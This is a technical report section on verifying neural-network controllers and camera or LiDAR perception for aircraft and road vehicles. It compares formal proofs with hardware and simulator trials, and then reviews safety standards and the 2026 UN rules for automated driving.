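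There is also reason to expect even a well-designed table to fail a strict proof. Its designers set a large penalty for collisions and a smaller one for unnecessary alerts, then minimised the expected total. Such a table can allow a very small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts, whereas a reachability proof fails if any collision is possible. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that designers judge these systems partly by the probability of a near mid-air collision. By that kind of measure, TCAS, the older system that ACAS X is meant to replace, cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do. Bak and Tran object that such an average can hide encounters like the overtaking one, in which the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

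## Verified controllers and aircraft cameras tested with real sensors

Most proofs about aircraft encounters assume that the network receives exact positions. For a machine steered by a camera or laser scanner, a closed-loop proof instead needs a model of the readings the sensor would send the network at each position. If the real sensor returns readings outside that model, the proof no longer applies.

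### A racing car with a proof

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, compared proofs with real driving on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives along a corridor with right-angle turns, steering only by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. A full scan has 1,081 rays with a range of 5 metres.

The controllers were trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from rewards. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units, took 21, 41 or 61 of the rays as inputs, and returned a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle was fixed, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

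The proof used a standard model of the car's motion and a geometric model of the corridor. If a wall is at distance d, a ray at angle α from the perpendicular measures d/cos α. With the wall 0.8 metres away, a ray at 60 degrees measures 1.6 metres. The geometric model assumes that every ray returns from the wall it hits.

Each controller had to keep a car at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds through a turn, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the corridor. Verisig, a tool that computes reachable sets, proved this for seven of the twelve controllers with 21 rays. It divided the strip into narrow pieces and needed roughly 42 to 115 processor-hours per controller. With 41 rays it finished 98 of 100 pieces for one controller, and with 61 rays it verified none. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest was spent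 modelling the corridor, because a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow both cases.

The team then tested all twelve 21-ray controllers in a real corridor of the same dimensions. Each made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered, for 240 runs in total. The table groups the results by training algorithm (DDPG or the newer TD3) and by whether Verisig completed a proof.

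| Controllers | Proof | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trained with TD3 | Yes, in pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 trained with DDPG | Yes, in pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | No | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults. When a reflective surface deflects a beam, the scanner registers no obstacle, so the network receives readings that look like a gap in the wall. Some of these faults occurred even with the reflective surfaces covered.

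The controllers with proofs crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered. The other five crashed in 5 of 50 and 21 of 50, so having a proof made little difference. The training algorithm had a large effect. The two DDPG controllers with proofs did worse on uncovered surfaces than the four without. The size of the pieces was more informative than whether Verisig had verified the controller. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller whose proof needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to its inputs, and the two that needed them crashed in 18 of 20 uncovered runs. Piece size is not a reliable test, though, because two controllers that Verisig could not verify at any size each completed eight of ten uncovered runs.

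These results don't invalidate the proofs, which hold for a corridor in which every beam returns. In the real corridor, some beams did not. The study counts as a trial on real equipment in this report.

### Modelling the missing readings

Once the team knew the cause, it could easily reproduce the crashes. With five rays missing around the turn, two of the DDPG controllers stayed safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two of the TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. But the team could not train a controller that tolerated these faults.

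In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues trained six new controllers and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three sensor models. One model gave nearly ideal readings, another dropped five random rays for a whole run, and the third was a network trained on the real LiDAR data from the earlier experiments. For each controller they estimated a risk value, where a negative value means, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of runs are safe. All six controllers had negative values with the nearly ideal sensor model and positive values with the other two. The controller with the lowest risk under nearly ideal readings had the highest risk under the sensor model learned from real data.

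Cleaveland and colleagues judged the learned model by comparing the steering commands it led to with those produced by real scans. For all six controllers, its commands were closer to the real ones than those from either of the other models. However, they could compare only the first three seconds of each run, on the straight part of the corridor, and the simulated faults that reproduced the crashes were around the turn.

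Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, returned to formal proof. They trained one network to predict which rays would fail at each position, and a second, the denoiser, to restore the missing readings before they reach the controller. They then used Verisig to prove that, with both networks included, one of the original TD3 controllers takes the turn safely from the same 20-centimetre strip. The proof was split into 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 processor-years in total.

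This proof depends on the fault model, which was trained on all 115 recorded runs, leaving none for a separate test. The version used in the proof labelled 87% of scans entirely correctly. Waite and colleagues also compared simulated runs (without the denoiser) with the real ones. For three controllers, the real cars were safe in 80%, 90% and 90% of runs, and the simulated ones in 88%, 92% and 98%. The fourth controller crashed in every real run, but 29% of its simulated runs were safe. The simulations therefore overestimated safety for all four controllers, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety proof. The model also predicts faults from position alone, so it can't represent a surface that deflects a beam on one run and returns it on the next. The team left testing the denoiser on the real car to future work, so the new proof applies to a research prototype.

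A bound on the perception error can replace a fault model. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) study a racing car that uses a network to estimate its position from LiDAR and a conventional controller to steer. They set the bound from recorded errors using a statistical method called conformal prediction. In the method's simplest form, engineers record 99 runs, note the largest error in each, and use the 95th smallest of these as the bound. The error on a new run then stays within the bound with probability at least 95%. Geng and colleagues set different bounds for different regions of the track, since the errors depend on where the car is, and then compute the reachable set for all errors within those bounds. The 95% figure applies only to new runs under the same conditions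 as the recorded ones, so it would no longer hold if, for example, a mirror were added to the corridor. This work is also a research prototype.

### Replacing a taxiing camera with an image generator

Cameras are harder to model than laser scanners. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method exists for mathematically describing the range of images a real camera might produce.

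Much of the work on this problem concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement, that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

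Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a smaller network for the same task. (The Katz here is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) Its input is a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. Even 128 inputs are too many for a closed-loop proof that divides the input space into cells, so the team replaced the camera with a second network that produces the images:

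1. They collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and turned by up to 30 degrees.
2. They trained a generator by a method in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from the originals. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers, z₁ and z₂, for everything else that changes the view, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
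3. They connected the generator's output to the taxiing network's input. The combined network has four inputs.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands that any values of z₁ and z₂ could produce.
5. From those ranges and the equations of motion, they computed which cells the aircraft could reach.

Researchers proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. If it starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

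The exact guarantee covers an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, moves as the equations state, and receives only images that the generator can produce with z₁ and z₂ between −0.8 and 0.8. Within these limits it is strong, because it holds even if z₁ and z₂ change arbitrarily at every step. The range was originally −1 to 1, but the team narrowed it after finding unrealistic images near the edges in the first verification results. This was sensible, but it means the proof covers fewer images. The guarantee is also only that the aircraft will not leave the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, which is much weaker than Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

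Later work made such proofs less conservative. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports a taxiing case in which analysing two control steps together proved safety at three seconds, while the baseline method and a one-step version could not. The study's larger networks handle colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. These are still research prototypes.

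### Replacing the camera with an error table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed a full-size TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images rather than modelling the images. They grouped the positions into five ranges and the headings into three, and counted how often the network confused one range with another. The table gives the results for the heading.

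| Actual heading | Images | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates replace the camera and the network in a model of the taxiing aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random from the tables, applies the controller's rule, and moves the aircraft. The program PRISM calculates the exact probability that the aircraft goes more than 8 metres off the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

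For example, if an aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, multiplying the published rates through the model gives a 39% chance that its first command is an unnecessary turn. The chance that a second turn in the same direction then takes it past the 35-degree limit is about 1%. But the model is coarse, with only three headings, so two consecutive turns in the same direction always count as a violation.

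The result is a probability that depends on several assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the images must be independent samples from the conditions of use, and that those conditions must not change. They also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other. In the model, the error at each step is also independent of earlier errors, but if low sun makes the network misjudge the heading in one image, it will probably do so in the next. If errors were independent, an aircraft that keeps heading straight would appear to be heading left three times in a row with probability 0.304³, or 2.8%, but if errors persist, the probability could be as high as 30%.

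The rates are also estimates. The team used a second program to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but it completed no more than four steps in two hours. The intervals leave out any confusion that never occurred in the data. For instance, none of the 398 images from the far left led to an estimate on the right, but even if the images are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

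Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. The check rejected 18% of the images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%. The system they analyzed is experimental, and they left validation with hardware simulations to future work. Other engineers have paired a taxiing network with a separate runtime monitor.

### When a proof about generated images carries over

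A proof about a generator's images would also cover the camera if the generator could produce every image the camera might deliver at each position. Katz and colleagues tested how close their generator came to this by searching for the nearest image it could produce to each training image. Most were close, and the largest difference was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Simulated taxi runs also looked similar with original and generated images.

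This supports the claim that the generator reproduces its training data. It is weak evidence about a real camera, because the training images came from a simulator and the team did not hold any back for the test. They left other weather and times of day to future work. A small difference in pixels also does not guarantee a small difference in steering. Even though the racing car's fault model learned from real scans, it made a controller that always crashed look safe in 29% of runs. Geng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the validity of generated images as a substitute for the real environment "remains in question".

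Engineers could strengthen the argument by extending the proof to every image within some distance ε of a generated one, then checking whether new images from a real camera fall within that distance. Katz and colleagues list this combination of generated images and added noise as future work. A larger ε covers more real images but makes the proof harder.

A more direct test would compare steering commands. The reachability analysis uses only the range of commands computed for each cell, so a real image does not have to resemble a generated one as long as the network's command for it falls within the range for the aircraft's true position and heading. Engineers could taxi a real aircraft, measure its position independently of the camera, and check every command against the range. If all the commands on a run are within range and the aircraft moves as the equations state, the proof covers that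 run.

The sample size should be the number of runs rather than images, because consecutive images are nearly the same. If 300 independent runs produced no command outside its range, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of runs under the same conditions would produce one. That bound is much looser than aviation's limit for flight-critical functions, but the runs would test whether the proved result holds with a real camera, which the simulator comparison does not do.

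A different airport or season would need new data, and Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use it in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They start from an error table, but give each rate as an interval and compute a minimum safety probability that holds for every combination of rates within the intervals. They then use data from the new environment to estimate how likely its rates are to lie within those intervals. The result might be, for example, 95% confidence that the system is safe with probability at least 99%.

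Suppose the interval for the rate of mistaking a straight heading for a left one is 28% to 33%, and the network makes this mistake on 30 of 100 images at a new airport. The observed rate is within the interval, but with only 100 images, there is only about a 40% chance that the true rate is too. With 900 mistakes in 3,000 images, the chance is about 99%. Peper and colleagues tested their method on an artificial navigation task and on Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which a weak car has to climb a hill, so it is still a research prototype.

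### Runway objects and landing cameras

Airbus collected video on 400 flights over two years in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, which ended in 2020. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used real images from taxiing aircraft to test a network that labels each image as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

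The team used the verifier Marabou to check local robustness around the correctly labelled images. It tested three kinds of change: noise, which can alter each pixel separately; brightness, which shifts all pixels by the same amount; and contrast. A brightness change adds only one unknown to the problem, whatever the image size, so it is much easier to check than noise. The table shows the noise and brightness results for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, with changes given as fractions of the full brightness scale.

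| Change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

For contrast changes of up to 10%, the network was provably robust on 1,103 of the 1,145 images. Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network tolerates changes in brightness and contrast better than noise, because outdoor lighting is hard to predict, whereas engineers can partly filter out camera noise.

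Each of these guarantees covers only one recorded image and one kind of change to it. A proof for an even shift in brightness does not cover a shadow across half the object, and no proof covers the view from a metre further along the taxiway. The analysis excludes the 197 images that the network got wrong. The classifier is a research prototype tested on recorded data, and Elboher and colleagues state that Airbus will not use these networks as such in its products. Their proofs do not cover the project's landing functions.

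In a common design for landing, a network finds fixed points on the runway, such as its corners, and ordinary geometry then calculates the aircraft's position from them. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for such systems, describes earlier work that formally verified these networks and obtained robustness guarantees. The guarantees apply to the perception stage, so a bound on the error in the image must still be converted into a bound on the aircraft's position. For example, if a runway 2,000 metres away appears 30 pixels wide, an error that makes it appear 31 pixels wide reduces the calculated distance by about 65 metres.

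*LARD 2.0* also points out that work on landing cameras typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describes the operational design domain in detail. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge which real landing approaches a guarantee covers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines the features that a runway network computes internally. This can help show whether the network relies on the runway or on some accidental cue, but it does not prove anything about the network's outputs.

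### Recent trials on hardware

Two recent studies tested controllers on physical machines, but neither tested a formally verified camera controller. *FalconWing* (2025) describes a very light fixed-wing aircraft for indoor research that lands using a camera. The team made ten real landing attempts and measured the touchdown points from marks left by powder on the landing gear. They then replayed each attempt in their simulator from the same starting state. All ten simulated landings succeeded, with an average distance of 0.37 metres from the centre line. A controller that received the exact simulated position averaged 0.15 metres. The team could not run that controller on the real aircraft because the test area had no system for measuring the aircraft's true state. Comparing commands with the ranges computed in a proof would require the same measurement. The study's paired real and simulated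 landings are a good model for testing a proof.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) used statistical verification, which estimates from many simulated runs how often a controller stays safe. Their method alternates between training the controller and checking it, and produces a region of starting states in which the controller statistically meets the safety requirement. This region was 224 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a simulated four-rotor drone, and about six times as large for a cart balancing a pole. In physical experiments, including some with severe disturbances, the controllers consistently outperformed both conventional and learned alternatives. Curcio and colleagues also found that the size of the verified region indicated, before deployment, how good a controller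 was. In the racing-car study, by contrast, a completed proof was a poor predictor of which controllers would crash.

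## Camera perception in road vehicles

A road vehicle's perception system has to recognise far more than a runway or a centre line. *Generate and Verify* (2020) argues that engineers cannot formally specify most of the properties they want from a perception system. "Detect every pedestrian", for example, would need a precise description of every image that contains a pedestrian. Engineers usually specify local robustness instead, for example to noise, a change in brightness or a small rotation. If the network steers, they can also set limits on its steering angle.

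### What a pixel box contains

An 8-bit camera stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a specification allows changes of 2/255, each value can move by at most two steps, so it has up to five possible values. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values, so the specification covers up to 5²⁷⁰⁰ images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁷. Nearly all of them look like the original with a faint speckle. The set also includes patterns that an attacker calculates from the network's weights, with every value moved two steps in the most harmful direction. Real sensor noise would practically never produce such a pattern.

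The same box leaves out many ordinary changes. Suppose a sign has a dark border with value 20 next to a white area with value 200. If the image shifts by one pixel, a value along that edge changes by 180, while the box permits a change of only 2. Glare can raise a value from 100 to 255, and a raindrop on the lens can change a whole patch by dozens of steps. Even brightening the entire image by three steps, which hardly anyone would notice, falls outside the box.

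A larger box doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel value can change by 128 steps, the box around every image contains the same uniform grey picture. The network can give that picture only one label, so it cannot be robust around both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

A better specification describes the change itself, so a rotation, like the brightness changes in the Airbus study, needs only one unknown number. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) defined robustness to such geometric and lighting changes and showed that earlier definitions could not express it.

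*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to camera movements in three dimensions. For a flat object such as a road sign, an exact formula maps each pixel in the new view to its position in the old one. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns sideways by 0.1 degrees, a point at the centre of the image moves by 1,000 × tan 0.1°, or about 1.7 pixels. A slightly loose mounting bracket could therefore take the image outside the 2/255 box.

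Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a range of movement, such as a sideways turn of 0 to 5 degrees.
2. Calculate each pixel's value at several angles in that range, and fit straight lines just above and below those values.
3. Use a limit on how fast the value can change with the angle to move the lines apart until they provably enclose every value between the samples.
4. Pass the lines to a verifier, which checks whether the network's label can change.

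The formula assumes that the object is flat, that nothing blocks the view, and that engineers know the lens distortion.

### Traffic signs

Durand and colleagues applied the method to networks from the yearly verification competition, using 100 images from each dataset. They tested three camera rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to a metre in three directions. On the traffic-sign networks, they certified no images for any of the six motions. They certified more on simpler networks, such as those for handwritten digits, where they certified 61% of images when the camera rolled, 25% when it turned sideways and 5% when it tilted up or down.

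The zero does not mean that camera movement makes these networks misread every sign, because the verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign checks and the space between the fitted lines can include images that no movement would produce. Moving the view also leaves gaps at the edge of the image, which Durand and colleagues first filled with black. Filling them with mirrored image content instead did not change the result, so they ruled out the black fill as the cause.

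*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's three traffic-sign networks. Most or all of their weights are limited to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy but makes verification harder. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that none of the tools in the 2022 competition could handle these networks. The 2025 competition includes 45 verification problems for them, covering three random images per network and five sizes of pixel change, so even a perfect score would show little about traffic signs in general.

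Accuracy on foreign signs is a more practical concern. The largest of the three networks labels 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the test includes only sign types found in the German data. A robustness proof around a German image does not cover the errors on Belgian and Chinese images.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) studied a network whose weights are probability distributions, which lets it express uncertainty. The network had to distinguish only two German signs, "construction ahead" and the 50 km/h limit, and the verifier certified 53.8% of 250 images. More unusually, the verifier also proved that the network's output stayed uncertain for nine of ten foreign signs. This could be useful on the road, because a car can slow down when its camera software reports high uncertainty.

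### Object detectors

An object detector returns a label and a box for each object it detects. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is awkward to bound because moving an edge can first raise it and then lower it. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 and the predicted box matches it on three sides, while small image changes can move its right edge anywhere between 8 and 12. The IoU is 80/100 = 0.8 with the edge at 8, 1 at 10 and 100/120 = 0.83 at 12, so it never falls below 0.8. A verifier that bounds the two areas separately gets 80 to 100 for the shared area and 100 to 120 for the total, so its lower bound on the IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. If the requirement is an IoU of at least 0.7,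 the verifier can't prove it, even though it holds.

*VerifIoU* (2024) avoids this by bounding the whole ratio at once, which gave better results on a network that finds runways. The method handles a single box and does not yet cover YOLO, a family of detectors widely used on road images, or the step that removes duplicate boxes. The paper also leaves open what IoU value engineers should require, and from what distance.

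The competition's small YOLO-style detector, described by Kaulen and colleagues, produces 845 boxes per image, five for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid. The property requires only one of these raw boxes to be right. It does not cover the removal of duplicates, so later software could discard the correct one.

Another set of competition problems concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead. A generator draws a camera image from a chosen distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. *Generate and Verify* proposed this kind of specification in 2020. Engineers can inspect a counterexample as a picture, because it comes as a set of scene settings that the generator can draw. Like the proofs about generated taxiway images, these results cover only scenes that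 the generator can draw.

For detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner, *COMMIT* (2024) uses sampling. It runs the detector on many randomly disturbed copies of the input, takes the median of each measurement of the bounding box, and calculates a lower bound on the IoU. The bound applies to the median of many runs, so a car that ran the detector once per image would not have this guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues also used sampling for networks too large to analyze exactly, and their guarantees are likewise probabilistic.

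### An Audi network that follows the road

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues from Audi, the supplier DENSO and the German research institute fortiss checked a network that Audi had developed. The network takes a camera image and returns the next point on the road the car should head for and the car's orientation there. It served as a backup to a conventional system that first detects objects and lane markings.

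The goal was to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixel values, so a small extra network was trained to recognise it from the values in one of the main network's last layers. The verifier looks for values in that layer for which the extra network reports a right-hand bend and the main network suggests steering far left. Starting at that layer also avoids analysing the earlier layers, which would be too large.

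The verifier needs limits on the values in that layer. Cheng and colleagues used the ranges they had observed in training data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. Limits that allowed for every possible image, including pure noise, would be far too loose. In the car, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves its observed range, because the proof does not apply to that image.

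Under these conditions, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on one, and they suspected that a limitation of the network itself was the reason. The second property is at least as important, because a car that drives straight on at a bend leaves the road.

The proof also relies on the extra network recognising every right-hand bend, because the verifier doesn't check any that the network misses. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the team could only train recognisers that did hardly better than chance. The main network had probably discarded information about those conditions before its last layers, because steering didn't require it.

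The work was a research evaluation on recorded data, and Cheng and colleagues do not say whether Audi ever used the network in a production car.

### Steering proofs between test conditions

In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher tried to prove properties of steering in weather and light that nobody had driven in. They studied networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. All their evidence comes from drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway and an urban main road with tighter corners. The car travelled at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering.

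For each road, the team trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. They learned from larger networks that would have taken too much computation to verify.

The verification has four steps:

1. At each sampled position on the road, render a clear image and an image in, say, fog from exactly the same viewpoint.
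2. Blend the two with a single number s, where s = 0 is the clear image and s = 1 the foggy one. Each pixel has the value clear + s × (foggy − clear).
3. Divide the range of s into 16 parts and use CROWN, the verifier that computes linear bounds, to find how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image.
4. Average these deviations along the road and compare the result with a limit.

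The limit comes from the width of the lane. The car is 2.164 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, so the car can be up to 0.668 metres off centre before it crosses a line. A constant steering error δ, held for T seconds, moves the car sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L), where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car to the line. A network therefore passes if its average deviation stays below 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths along the road. CROWN covers all the combinations in a few minutes, whereas trying just ten strengths at each of the urban road's 133 positions would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations.

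The table compares the proofs with simulated laps in the full-strength condition. It leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
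| Urban, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Urban, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

CROWN proved the property in five of the 12 cases, and the car stayed in its lane in all five. The verification result matched what happened on the laps in all six highway cases and in four of the six urban ones. The highway results are weaker evidence because the team chose T using the highway laps and kept it for the urban road.

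In the two urban cases that disagree, the proof fails because the limit can be exceeded. Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of fog or darkness strengths that push the average about 20% past it. These combinations change the strength from one position to the next, always in the most harmful way, whereas each lap used the same strength throughout.

The property does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane, because an average can hide a dangerous stretch of road. The sampled positions are 1.6 seconds apart, and by the same formula, a steering error of 1.68 degrees held for that long moves the car a metre sideways, well past the line. Yet it adds only about 0.01 degrees to an average over 133 positions. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried limiting the error on the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well, since a car can often correct a brief error.

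Two of the failures show this weakness. On the urban road, the network trained only in clear conditions left the lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At full strength, its average deviation was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. The average probably missed a fault that was present at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues instead attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, where the average does exceed the limit, but that cannot be the cause because the laps took place at full strength.

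The one urban case that CROWN certified was close to failure, because the car drifted up to 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane and the margin is also 2.19 feet. The proof covers only the extra deviation due to low sun, and the same network already drifted 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

It is also unclear how well the blends represent real weather. In real fog, the light from an object fades exponentially with distance. If thick fog lets through 25% of the light from a distant sign and 81% from a nearer object, fog of half the density lets through 50% and 90%. Matching this takes a blend with s = 0.67 for the sign but s = 0.53 for the nearer object, so no single value of s reproduces the thinner fog across the whole image. Blending day and night images doesn't reproduce dusk either, partly because the night images include headlights.

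The study used no real driving data. The team considered a public collection of real photographs that pairs bad-weather and clear views of the same places, but the photographs in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and scene also differ. They also tried a standard fog formula. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it at random. The networks are research prototypes, and nobody has driven them at the intermediate strengths where the calculation predicts failures.

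### Proofs about driving rules

Some well-known safety proofs for self-driving cars do not concern perception at all. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the supplier Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of rules for keeping safe distances and giving way. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, ρ is 1 second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 metres.

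If the rear car keeps this gap and responds as the rule requires, it provably cannot hit the front car under these assumptions. The reasoning resembles Teuber and colleagues' proof for a car approaching a slower one, and both proofs take distances and speeds as given. If the camera software estimates a gap of 110 metres when the real gap is 95, the car breaks the rule without detecting it. If the software misses the front car entirely, the car doesn't apply the rule at all. Proofs about the driving rule and the camera network therefore cover different parts of the system, and neither can replace the other.

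*Certified Control* (2021) describes one way to make a car depend less on its perception being correct. The main software passes the lane lines it detects to a simpler program, along with the image and the settings used to detect them. The simpler program checks that the lines have a plausible shape, for example that they are roughly parallel, and that they match markings in the image. This can catch a line that the network detected where none exists, but a marking left over from roadworks could pass both tests.

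### What road approval asks for

Ghalan and colleagues list the main safety standards for automated vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in components, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera dazzled by the sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers the autonomous product as a whole. According to Ghalan and colleagues, these standards depend on engineers being able to list the ways a component might fail, which is hardest to do for the networks that drive best.

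Standards of this kind are not laws. The main new legal texts come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer has to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer's evidence includes:

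- an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life;
- results from simulation, track tests and real roads, with proof that the simulation tools are credible;
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use;
- a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

These requirements depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The manufacturer's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft does not set one performance figure that every vehicle has to reach. An expert comment in the University of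 Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) describes the approach as technology-neutral. A manufacturer could therefore include a proof about a network in its safety case, but the published rules do not require one.

The UN rules for self-driving cars exist in two versions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries with other systems, including the United States. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months to object. If that date is right, no vehicle could have received approval under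 Regulation 185 by early December 2026.

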